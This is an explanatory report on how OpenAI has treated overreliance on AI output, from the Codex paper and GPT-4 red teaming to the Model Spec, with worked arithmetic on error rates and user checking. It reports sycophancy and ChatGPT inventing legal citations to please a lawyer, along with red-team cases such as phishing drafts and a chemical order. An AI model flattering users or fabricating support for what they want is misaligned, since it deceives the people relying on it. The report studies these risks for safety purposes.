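# Overreliance as a Risk Category at OpenAI, from GPT-4 Red Teaming to the Model Spec

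## What overreliance means and which documents record it

Overreliance is accepting or depending on an AI system's output more than its accuracy warrants, so that errors go unnoticed. Researchers had studied it in pilots, doctors and other users of automated systems long before chatbots. OpenAI listed it among the risks it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The company has since rewritten its rules for users several times and issued the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

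A lawyer's brief filed the same month in a New York lawsuit is an example of overreliance. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents for the argument that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. He had never used ChatGPT before, assumed that it was "like a super search engine", and asked it for cases. It gave him cases with plausible names and citations, and on 1 March 2023 a colleague signed and filed the brief that cited them. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) found that ChatGPT had made the cases up. Schwartz testified that when Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not locate most of them, he assumed they were unpublished or hard to access and "just never thought it could be made up."

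Castel did not accept all of this. Schwartz had searched for the full text of one decision and failed to find it, though it is unclear whether he did so before the March brief or only before a second filing in April. He and his colleague then stood by the cases after two court orders, and Castel found bad faith. Only the early part of the story is therefore a clear example of overreliance, when a lawyer asked for cases and did not check the ones he received. The brief also predates GPT-4 by about two weeks, so it is not evidence about that model in particular.

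### The terms

In Mata's case, ChatGPT produced a hallucination, which is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact, and Schwartz failed to catch it. Overreliance refers only to the lawyer's failure. If he had looked up the citations and removed them, ChatGPT would still have hallucinated, but he would not have overrelied on it.

Researchers usually treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) counts both accepting an incorrect output and inappropriately delegating a decision as overreliance. Trust makes both more likely, but people also rely on a tool to save time or effort. Someone with a deadline may paste in an answer she is unsure of. OpenAI's definition for GPT-4 included both excessive trust and dependence, which makes it broader than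 most laboratory definitions.

Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject or ignore correct output that would have helped. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to a patient's death. Because of this risk, a warning that makes people suspicious of all output may leave them no better off, even though it will reduce overreliance.

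The better aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in a given case. Calibration also describes how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated model has 70% confidence in its answers, 70% of them are right. A user who ignores those percentages will still have poorly calibrated trust in the model.

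Automation bias, the human tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own checks or contrary evidence, contributes to overreliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether a language model over-relies on a code-scanning program, borrows two terms from older research. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as Schwartz did, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for the weak points in a contract, gets three and never looks for a fourth has made an error of omission. The evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers both kinds of error, in aviation and task monitoring as well as in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. The strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a figure measured in aviation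 may not apply to chatbots.

Accepting a single error also differs from a habit of reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for the pattern of substituting a system for one's own judgement and learning over time. This can happen even when every answer is correct, since a person may still lose a skill. Emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot that may displace human relationships or disrupt daily life, can also occur without any wrong answers.

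### The two usual measures

Where there are answers to count, experimenters can compute two fractions. They follow the definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance:

- Overreliance = wrong outputs that the user accepts ÷ all wrong outputs
- Underreliance = right outputs that the user rejects ÷ all right outputs

Suppose that a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user sorts them like this:

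| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Her overreliance is 15/20, or 75%, and her underreliance is 4/80, or 5%. She can tell right answers from wrong ones slightly, since she accepts 95% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, but this barely improves her results. A user who accepted everything would have an overreliance of 100% and would still make the correct choice 80 times. She makes it 81 times, because she rejects five wrong answers but also four right ones.

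The model is wrong in 20% of its answers and her overreliance rate, the share of those wrong answers she accepts, is 75%, so 15% of all answers are errors she doesn't notice. A developer could halve that figure by halving the model's errors, even if she remained just as overreliant. So when a company claims to have reduced the risk, a drop in unnoticed errors doesn't show whether the model improved or users became more careful.

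The two factors may not be independent, either. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as models improve, because the output looks more convincing. If the error rate fell to 10% while overreliance rose to 100%, ten errors in every hundred answers would get through, compared with 7.5 if overreliance had not changed. The user would still be better off than before, but by less than the gain in accuracy suggests. How much overreliance rises with capability is an empirical question.

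Studies also disagree about which cases to count, and the choice can change the result a lot. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's, which excludes those where the user would have made the same mistake unaided. If the user above had already reached the same wrong answer in 8 of the 15 errors she accepted, 12 wrong outputs would remain, of which she switched to 7. Her overreliance would drop from 75% to 58% with no change in what she did.

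*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, measures overreliance as a share of the cases where the humans were right at first. The AI misled them in 1.7% of those cases, while they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help. Overreliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on an incorrect answer. The 1.7% figure is less reassuring than it looks because its base, as stated, includes cases where the AI was also right and could not have misled anyone. For the same reason, it isn't comparable to a 75% figure that counts only wrong outputs.

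All of these measures require an answer that is clearly right or wrong and a moment when the user accepts or rejects it. Conversations with a chatbot often have neither. A user may keep the outline of a reply but reject one of its facts, or ask so many follow-up questions that it is unclear who came up with the conclusion. Advice about a marriage can't be checked against a correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose defining overreliance by its outcome, as cases where someone relies on the model and does not achieve what she wanted. This definition covers personal advice, but it also counts people who relied on the model sensibly and failed through bad luck.

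They also concede that the evidence of harm consists largely of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures. The lack of measures is a fair reason not to treat the thin evidence as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that the problem is large.

### Who defers to whom

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The model defers to the user, whereas Schwartz deferred to the model. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong and the model gives way, the model has been sycophantic, but the user has not yet overrelied on anything.

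The two can reinforce each other. Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant", and later ones asked for cases in support. Arguing a side on request is not sycophantic in itself, but as Castel put it, the chatbot complied with the requests for cases "by making them up", and it invented the cases the lawyer hoped to find. A user in that position can easily mistake a repetition of his own view for independent confirmation. Ibrahim and colleagues say more generally that sycophantic replies can pass for definitive ones, particularly when they match what the user already believes.

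A developer can test sycophancy without human subjects, by giving the model a mistaken opinion and checking whether its answer shifts to agree, but to measure overreliance the developer has to observe which outputs people accept and reject. A good score on sycophancy therefore doesn't indicate how many wrong answers people accept.

### Where OpenAI writes these risks down

External red teaming is testing by people outside the developer who probe a model for flaws and harmful behaviour. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give four purposes for it: finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, bringing in expert knowledge and getting an independent assessment. Some of their sample questions go straight to reliance, such as where a model's limitations in the natural sciences might pose risks if people relied on it in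 high-stakes contexts. The testers' findings go to OpenAI, which can build automated tests from them. (Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, the first author, is also a co-author of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues.)

The public learns of the results mainly through system cards, which are reports that developers publish with a model to describe its risks, tests and safeguards.

OpenAI's usage policies are its rules on what users and developers may do with its models. Under the *Usage policies* (2026), a person who breaks these rules may lose access.

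The Model Spec, first issued in May 2024, sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says that OpenAI planned to use it as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who shape models through human feedback. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the main audience more broadly as humans, including employees, users, developers and policymakers, and calls the document partly a target that current models do not fully meet. The Model Spec is therefore evidence of what OpenAI intends, but it provides little evidence of what a given model does.

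The same risk can take a different form in each document, because the documents cover different parties. A system card can describe a failure that involves both a model that errs convincingly and a person who doesn't catch the error. Usage policies apply only to the person, so they address the risk by imposing a duty, such as the rule against automating high-stakes legal or medical actions without human review. The Model Spec governs the model and addresses the risk through a trait the model should have, such as the 2024 default "Express uncertainty".

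Part of the risk can be left out each time. A second lawyer reviewed Mata's brief for style and grammar before signing it, so a rule that required only human review would not have caught its more serious errors. An expression of doubt does not help a reader who skips it. Slow harms, such as losing a skill over years of use, are hard to address in a rule for one customer or an instruction about one reply.

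### The main documents, 2021 to 2026

- 2021: OpenAI's research paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code. Ahmad and colleagues count the risk assessment at its launch as groundwork for later red teaming.
- 2022: a hazard analysis of code-writing models, which followed the Codex work.
- 15 February 2023: a single set of usage policies, in place of separate rules on use cases and content.
- March 2023: the GPT-4 system card, with overreliance among its listed risks.
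- 8 May 2024: the first draft of the Model Spec.
- 2024: system cards for GPT-4o and o1.
- 21 November 2024: OpenAI's white paper on external red teaming.
- 12 February 2025: a revised Model Spec, with renewed emphasis on customisation and intellectual freedom.
- August 2025: the GPT-5 system card.
- 29 October 2025: one universal set of usage policies for all OpenAI products and services.
- 25 March 2026: OpenAI's essay on its approach to the Model Spec, together with a set of tests of how well models comply.
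- 18 August 2026: a Model Spec update with a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", announced in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).
- 21 October 2026: revised usage policies, with clearer requirements for high-stakes uses, effective 20 November 2026.

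## Where the category came from and what the GPT-4 red team added

OpenAI gave overreliance its own heading in a July 2021 research paper, twenty months before GPT-4 came out and more than a year before the company began recruiting outside testers for the model in August 2022. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which also covers overreliance, credits those testers with having "identified initial risks that motivated safety research", but they did not discover this one. It is harder to establish how much they added to what OpenAI already knew about it.

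### The Codex paper

The 2021 paper introduced Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. In section 7.1, "Over-reliance", OpenAI called over-reliance one of the key risks of using such models in practice. It worried that Codex would suggest code that looks right but doesn't do what the programmer wanted, and it expected this to affect novices in particular. Suppose a beginner asks for a function that removes duplicate entries from a customer list. The code runs without an error and returns a shorter list, but it has merged every pair of customers who share a surname. Only someone who reads the code or checks the list will notice.

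OpenAI thought that writing documentation to remind users of the model's limits was straightforward in concept. It saw keeping users vigilant as less straightforward, and called for experiments on how to do so across levels of experience, interface designs and tasks. It also warned that guarding against automation bias might become harder as models improved.

Codex's scores illustrate that warning. On a test set of short programming problems, the largest version solved about 29% on the first attempt. A programmer whose tool fails that often soon learns to check everything. If it failed only once in twenty times, she would have to check nineteen good suggestions for every bad one, and she might well stop checking.

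Section 7.1 of the Codex paper contains a forecast and a request for research, and reports no experiment with programmers. The paper settles who named the risk first at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that anyone there had measured it.

### How the hazard analysis worked

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the method in detail a year later. All five authors had also worked on the Codex paper. They borrowed hazard analysis from safety-critical systems, where engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how bad and likely each event would be, and decide what to do about it.

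They first tested what Codex could do, because estimates of likelihood need some idea of a system's abilities and nobody yet had a full picture of this one's. Codex coped with two or three variables that depended on each other and struggled with four or more. It failed at tasks in which several processes had to run at once without interfering. The team then went through six sources of hazard:

- applications
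- alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what the user intends
- system design and implementation
- regulatory and legal oversight
- defence and security
- economic and environmental impacts

Each hazard received a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The pair of values, such as 2B, is the hazard's risk index, and each index has a decision attached to it:

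| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2: Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3: Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
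| 4: Minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" meant stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. "Undesirable" meant upper management had to decide whether to accept the risk. The team then looked for controls, such as a safeguard or a change to the product, and re-estimated the index with those in place.

One of their published examples comes close to overreliance. A coder enters a prompt that contains a bug, and the tool completes it with further defects, leaving users of the resulting software with a security hole. The team rated this 2B, or unacceptable. They expected automatic code analysis, targeted training and documentation of the model's limits to lower the rating to 2C, meaning that the harm would be just as severe but less likely, and management would decide whether to accept the risk. The harm occurs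 only if the coder accepts the bad suggestion, but the table describes the hazard as a fault in Codex and files it under alignment.

The paper discusses overreliance itself under system design and implementation. Khlaaf and colleagues describe developers who trust the model to produce mission-critical output, such as documentation or comments, and so miss safety-relevant details they would have caught if they had done the work by hand. They informally call this "falling asleep at the wheel". They classify a related problem, code that only looks correct, under alignment and note that it could harm novice programmers' learning.

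The Codex paper had treated convincing errors and inattentive users together. The hazard analysis separated them, which makes it easier to find a control for each. For inattentive users, the team suggested that designers highlight generated code, or add delays between calls to the model so that people have time to review the output. They also suggested documenting how much expertise a user needs to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They wrote that it was still an open question how far any of these controls would reduce the risk.

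The paper includes only a simplified sample of the risk table, with no row for overreliance. Overreliance would have been awkward to score because severity depends partly on how many people an error affects. An error with serious consequences for a few people is rated major, and one that affects many people is rated critical. If both were probable, the first would be undesirable and the second unacceptable, although the developer's lapse might be identical. Probability would have been harder to score than severity, because the team based its estimates on tests of what Codex could write, and such tests can't show how often a tired programmer stops reading the code.

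### Research outside OpenAI

In December 2021, between the two OpenAI papers, Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a six-category taxonomy of the ethical and social risks of language models. They connected overreliance with human-like systems, since a person who treats a chatbot as something like a human may trust it more than it deserves. This usefully extended the Codex paper's account, in which programmers overtrust Codex because its code looks right. A chatbot might gain the same trust through its manner, whatever the quality of its answers.

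The taxonomy was not wholly independent of OpenAI, however. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that its risks for code-writing models derive from the Codex work. OpenAI later explained that it had chosen areas for GPT-4 testing partly because of "prior observed risks", citing this taxonomy and the hazard analysis. Because the two works are connected, they provide weaker confirmation than two independent sources would. "Observed" also overstates the evidence for overreliance, which the Codex paper had mostly predicted.

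Research on people who use automated advice offered better evidence. In *Overreliance on AI*, a review for Microsoft, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) drew on about 60 papers from several research areas to cover how overreliance happens, how to measure it, its consequences and how to reduce it. They argued that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures, but that users who overrely on a system struggle to oversee its weaknesses. This is a problem for any safety plan whose last step is a person checking the output.

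Their literature review appeared in June 2022, two months before OpenAI started looking for GPT-4 testers. The system card cites the review, rather than OpenAI's own testing, for the claim that users become less likely to challenge a model as their trust grows and its mistakes become harder to spot. Microsoft's researchers continued this work without needing red teaming. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) sets three goals for interface design, based on barriers to appropriate reliance that the researchers had seen in several studies. Those goals inform a framework that helps product teams identify and reduce overreliance.

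### Who tested GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting external experts in the same month. It engaged more than 50 in all, and the card thanks 41 testers by name. Most had expertise in one of these fields:

- fairness, alignment research, trust and safety work in industry, or misinformation
- chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk or cybersecurity
- economics, human-computer interaction, law, education or healthcare

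The last group matters most here because its members could have told OpenAI a great deal about overreliance. Specialists in human-computer interaction study how people use machines, and teachers and doctors have a fair idea of what their students or patients will believe.

OpenAI started with a hypothesis about which areas carried the highest risk, had people test those areas, and adjusted as it went. It chose the areas based on factors that included earlier research and growing interest from users. Overreliance already had a place in that research, so OpenAI probably expected to find it. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI (2023) listed over-reliance among the risks "we foresee", next to bias, disinformation and privacy.

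OpenAI acknowledged the red team's limits. It had picked people for their research or experience in the risk areas, which favoured those with higher degrees or industry backgrounds. The red teamers also typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. OpenAI thought this selection had likely influenced how they interpreted particular risks. It also thought its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms."

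Overreliance was that kind of risk, so the bias would have made testers more likely to mention it. Even if many testers raised it, that would be weak evidence that they had arrived at it independently. The selection of testers probably also made them less likely to see overreliance happen. OpenAI brought in chemists to test chemistry and security specialists to test security, and people are best at catching errors in their own field. These experts are poor stand-ins for the beginner with the customer list, whom the Codex paper warned about.

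A more basic difficulty is that a tester who spots a false answer has not overrelied on it. She can report that the answer was convincing and predict that others would fall for it, but red teaming as OpenAI practises it does not usually record whether they do. Ahmad and colleagues describe the usual documentation as prompts paired with the model's replies, together with a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester judged it. Such a file contains the model's words and an expert's opinion of them, with no ordinary reader who believed them. (They were describing OpenAI's practice in general in 2024, and the GPT-4 forms may have been different.)

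The same white paper mentions as a limitation that people need more knowledge to judge an output's risk correctly as models become more capable. A tester can then miss a subtle error for the same reason a user would. If she does, she has overrelied on the model herself, and her report will not mention the error.

### What OpenAI credits to the testers

OpenAI often reported the testers' specific findings. The cybersecurity section of the GPT-4 system card reports that outside experts got GPT-4 to explain some vulnerabilities when the source code was short enough, but that the model did poorly at building working attacks. Another tester used the model to draft targeted phishing emails to a company's employees.

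In the chemistry example, one tester connected GPT-4 to tools that could search the literature, look up molecules, plan chemical syntheses and check whether a compound was for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the tester used this system to find alternative chemicals for sale and tried to order one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or made a mistake.

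Section 2.13, on overreliance, credits no observation to a red teamer and describes no test in which a person accepted a wrong answer. It mentions "early studies" but doesn't connect them to the outside experts.

This silence is weaker evidence than it may look. The section on privacy doesn't credit a tester either, and the card's acknowledgements say that the testers informed its risk assessments in general, so the section on overreliance may include a tester's findings without credit. The card also connects expert testing with overreliance in one passage, in the part on preparing GPT-4 for release. OpenAI says there that it used observations from its evaluations with experts to retrain the model, improve its internal safety systems and improve how users experience the model, and it gives reducing the risk of overreliance as the example of the last. That is some evidence that the testing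 influenced what OpenAI did about overreliance, but the passage doesn't identify the observation or the resulting change.

Testing did at least produce examples of convincing errors. In the section on weapons proliferation, OpenAI notes output that "often appeared persuasive" but had the same faults as the hallucinations described elsewhere. The passage does not mention any reader who believed the output.

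Ahmad and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 red team found the model could encrypt and decrypt text in variants such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. OpenAI responded by building further evaluations, in which one model encrypted or compressed a text and another tried to decrypt it. The white paper gives no comparable example for overreliance. Its example of discovering a new risk comes from the later voice mode of GPT-4o, and it names the natural sciences, autonomy and power-seeking, and cybersecurity among the areas OpenAI prioritised for GPT-4.

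Its appendix does include questions for testers in medicine and law about whether answers have become more over-confident and whether the model invents more citations. Mata's brief contained invented citations. But these sample questions date from November 2024, when the case was already well known, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI asked its testers in 2022.

### What five of the testers published in 2024

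Some of the testers later published research on the subject. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in September 2024. Five of its six authors, all but Fernando Martínez-Plumed, are in the card's list of testers: Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert, Yael Moros-Daval (listed as Yael Moros), Cèsar Ferri and José Hernández-Orallo.

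The researchers compared 32 models from three families: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the research project BigScience. Some were raw models, trained only to predict text. Developers had "shaped up" the others through training on instructions, human feedback or safety moderation. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models, but no GPT models, existed in exactly matched raw and shaped versions, which let the researchers separate the effect of shaping from the effect of size.

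The models worked on five kinds of task:

- additions of up to 100 digits
- anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- questions about the location and size of cities
- science questions, from basic to graduate level
- practical changes to a text, such as shortening the sessions in a conference timetable

The researchers put each question to the models in 15 wordings. In a first study with human participants, they looked for features that predicted how hard people expected a question to be, and used these to build a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Each score is the percentage of failures expected of an average person. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35. In a second study, people judged the models' answers, and the researchers counted how often participants judged a wrong answer to be correct.

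The study is relevant to overreliance because it sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, rather than just right or wrong. An avoidant reply may be a refusal or text that doesn't answer the question, so it doesn't give the user a wrong answer to rely on.

Larger, shaped-up models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to wording. But they also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave plausible but wrong answers instead. As a hypothetical example, suppose an old model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 10 wrong, while a new one answers 70 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 25 wrong. A user who accepts 60% of wrong answers from either model would accept 6 errors from the old one and 15 from the new one, even though the new model is correct much more often.

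Some of the old models' apparent caution was accidental, because the avoidant category includes replies in which a raw model rambled. Part of the decline in avoidance therefore reflects newer models having learned to stay on the subject, which is a reason to hesitate before calling them reckless, as the authors do. The distinction makes little difference to users, who can ignore rambling as easily as a refusal.

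Zhou and colleagues also found no range of easy questions in which the models either made no errors or made only errors that people could catch, so a person could not safely trust the models on easy questions and check only the hard ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty, after an allowance for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and was close to perfect only on the easier science questions. The paper gives the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", though it may succeed if the user types the sum with a plus sign.

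The participants in the second study often missed errors on difficult questions. This supports the card's concern that users fail to notice convincing mistakes, with evidence from ordinary readers, whom a red team lacks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) concludes from this that anyone measuring reliability needs more than a single correctness score. They also have to decide whether declining to answer counts as acceptable service, and find out how well the people who check the answers detect failure.

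The most recent OpenAI models in the study were two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so its failure rates can't be applied to the systems of 2026. The method is still useful, especially its separate count of questions the models avoided.

The paper also can't show what its authors told OpenAI in 2022. OpenAI chose testers for their existing research or experience in the risk areas. These five may already have been interested in reliability, and OpenAI may have invited them for that reason, so the paper isn't necessarily a public version of their red-team reports.

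### How much credit the red team deserves

The GPT-4 red team did not discover overreliance. The earlier Codex paper had already named the risk, described convincing errors and inattentive users, and predicted that better models would make the problem worse. Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on the Codex paper and led the hazard analysis, also commented on drafts of the GPT-4 card, so the idea could have reached the card without the red team.

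More plausibly, the red team confirmed a risk that OpenAI already knew about. In 2022 the company had analyzed the hazard for programmers, and it had a new model that anyone might consult about the law or their health. Experts in those fields could tell OpenAI whether GPT-4 made the same kind of convincing mistake outside code, and the passage on weapons suggests that it did. They could not confirm that people would fail to notice such mistakes. For that claim, OpenAI still depended on research such as Passi and Vorvoreanu's review.

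The testers may also have helped widen the category. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote about developers who miss details in code, while the card covers users of every kind. A team that included teachers, lawyers and health specialists would have encouraged this broader scope, but so would the release of a general-purpose chatbot on its own. The public record doesn't separate the two influences.

The GPT-4 system card gives overreliance its own section among twelve listed risks, but the Codex paper had already called it a key risk and put it first in its hazard analysis, so the red team can hardly have raised its priority much. The team's most likely contribution was modest. It supplied examples of GPT-4 being both wrong and persuasive in fields where OpenAI's own staff might not have noticed the errors. This is an inference from who the testers were and the work the card describes elsewhere, since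 section 2.13 includes no such examples.

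## What the GPT-4 system card said about overreliance

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI discussed overreliance in two places. Section 2.2, on hallucinations, includes the claim that they can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. Section 2.13 deals with overreliance itself in about a page. Together they make an argument with four steps:

1. GPT-4 makes up facts, doubles down on incorrect information and performs tasks incorrectly.
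2. It often does this more convincingly than earlier GPT models did.
3. As users come to trust the model and its mistakes get harder to detect, they challenge and verify its answers less.
4. Overreliance therefore probably increases as models become more capable and reach more people.

The first step has the best support. OpenAI had measured hallucinations in GPT-4, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also warns that the model can be "confidently wrong in its predictions". Asking "are you sure?" is the easiest check a user has, and if the model doubles down on its error, she comes away more confident in a wrong answer. The report also describes GPT-4 as sometimes "overly gullible" about false statements from users, so its agreement isn't a reliable check either.

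OpenAI gave two possible reasons for the second step: an authoritative tone, and errors mixed in with accurate, highly detailed information. Suppose a reply about a medicine makes ten claims, and one of them, the dose, is wrong. A reader who checks two claims at random has an 80% chance of missing the error, and the two correct claims she found would then give her reason to trust the rest.

OpenAI did not publish a test of whether GPT-4's errors were more convincing than those of earlier models. The closest figure in the system card is that human labellers preferred GPT-4's responses to those of a GPT-3.5 model on 70.2% of prompts, but this may be because GPT-4's responses were better. Some later evidence on presentation comes from *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of a system for tracking trust in AI tools. Structure, clarity and tone influenced how reliable participants found the output, even where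 the content was correct. One participant lost trust because of inaccurate legal terms. Such errors may alert users to a weaker model's unreliability, but users lose that clue when a model gets the terms right, even if it still gets the law wrong. However, this evidence comes from remarks in questionnaires and think-aloud sessions, which the researchers treated only as supplementary.

OpenAI took the third step from Passi and Vorvoreanu's literature review. A later experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, partly supports it. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI if they had more favourable attitudes toward AI or if correcting them took extra effort. This links trust to weaker checking but doesn't show that trust grows as people use a system.

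### Three ways to miss an error

OpenAI listed three ways in which overreliance can happen:

- Users may trust the model and so stop watching for errors.
- They may fail to provide oversight that suits the use and its context.
- They may use the model in fields where they lack expertise, which makes mistakes difficult to identify.

A translator who has read forty good drafts might stop comparing the next one with the original. A clinic might check one letter in ten, which is reasonable for appointment reminders but dangerous for discharge instructions. A tenant who asks about eviction law may read the answer carefully and still be unable to tell that it gives the wrong deadline.

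Each of them needs different help. A reminder to stay alert could help the translator but would do little for the tenant, who needs a source or a lawyer. The clinic needs a better rule about which letters to check. In the technical report, OpenAI recommended matching precautions in high-stakes contexts to the application, whether that meant human review, grounding in additional context, or avoiding such uses altogether.

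In Section 2.13, OpenAI also described a slower harm, that as users become more comfortable with the system, depending on it may hinder them from learning new skills or cause them to lose important ones. OpenAI cited no study for this. Weaker skills would make the other problems worse, since a programmer who no longer writes code will probably become worse at finding bugs in a model's code.

### When a more truthful model does more harm

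The claim in section 2.2 is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *v* the share of answers that the user checks. Assume that she checks right and wrong answers equally often, that her checks catch every error, and that she accepts whatever she doesn't check. Then:

Unnoticed errors = *e* × (1 − *v*)

| | Answers wrong | Answers checked | Unnoticed errors per 100 answers |
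|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Better model, far less checking | 10% | 40% | 6 |
| Better model, slightly less checking | 10% | 70% | 3 |
| Much better model, no checking | 3% | 0% | 3 |

The better model does more harm in the second row, as OpenAI feared, but less in the last two. It leaves the user worse off only if the share of answers that go unchecked grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks by. When the error rate halves, as it does here, the unchecked share has to more than double, from 20% to above 40%.

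Checking also cannot fall below zero. The user of the old model missed 4 errors per 100 answers, so if a new model makes fewer than 4, she would be better off even if she stopped checking. Someone who never checked can only gain from a more accurate model. The claim therefore applies mainly to careful users who become careless while the model still makes a fair number of mistakes.

OpenAI's wording can also be read as a weaker claim, that each remaining hallucination becomes more dangerous. This is true whenever people check less. In the table's second row, the chance that a given error goes unnoticed rises from 20% to 60%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on regulating hallucinations, makes a similar argument, which it calls the "accuracy paradox": users are tempted not to verify the output of more accurate models, which creates greater risk when hallucinations appear. Both claims can be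 true even if the total number of unnoticed errors falls.

#### From familiar to unfamiliar subjects

The GPT-4 system card says that users build trust in the model when it gives truthful information "in areas where they have some familiarity". They may then trust it in areas where they can't judge its answers.

An accountant might ask a model about tax, which she knows, and about medicine, which she doesn't. A new version makes almost no mistakes on tax, but its error rate on medicine falls only from 20% to 15%. If its record on tax leads her to check 30% of its medical answers instead of 80%, the medical errors she misses rise from 4 to 10.5 per 100 answers. This example supports OpenAI's claim better than the simple formula does, because her trust grows with the model's accuracy on tax, but the harm depends on its accuracy on medicine.

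Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran an experiment that resembles the accountant's situation. Psychology students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, which the student had felt unsure about, the model always argued against the student's first answer.

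Some of the students had answered that last question correctly, so the model was arguing for a wrong answer. Those students adopted its answer in 96% of cases if the model had been right all four times before, and in 71% if it had been right twice. The better record seems to have made the wrong answer easier to believe. However, the groups had only 24 and 21 students, and a model arguing to persuade people is a harsher test than ordinary use.

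Other results from the same four experiments count against OpenAI's account. Participants tended to rely heavily on the assistant at the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. When they got no feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that was always right 38%, so they weren't learning from its record. If people trust a model from the first conversation, they already did little checking when models were less accurate, so greater accuracy mostly helps them.

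*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews, suggests that many users are in this position. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) said they would accept the tool's summaries and reports without further checking. They were predicting their behavior and might act differently with their own work.

#### Checks that miss errors, and reach

The formula's most generous assumption is that checks catch every error. If a check catches only a share *c* of the errors it covers, unnoticed errors become *e* × (1 − *vc*). If the user of the better model still checks 80% of its answers but catches only half of the errors in them, because they have become subtler, she misses 6 per 100, up from 4. The tenant's checks catch too few errors (a low *c*), while the translator checks too little (a low *v*).

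A check that uses another AI system can fail too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used help from an AI fact-checker to rate whether statements were factual. Some forms of help were the most useful when the fact-checker was right but the most harmful when it was wrong, so they did not improve overall accuracy. Only one form, which showed the evidence and search results without the fact-checker's verdict, helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

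OpenAI's fourth step also refers to reach. If ten times as many people use a model in the same way, they will miss ten times as many errors but also get ten times as many correct answers. The increase in missed errors is nearly automatic and doesn't mean that anyone is using the model less sensibly.

Techzine reported that hallucinations had gradually declined in earlier models, but that this trend did not seem to continue with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI, o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones. A model like that can seem more knowledgeable while its users miss more errors, even if they check as much as before.

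### What OpenAI asked of developers

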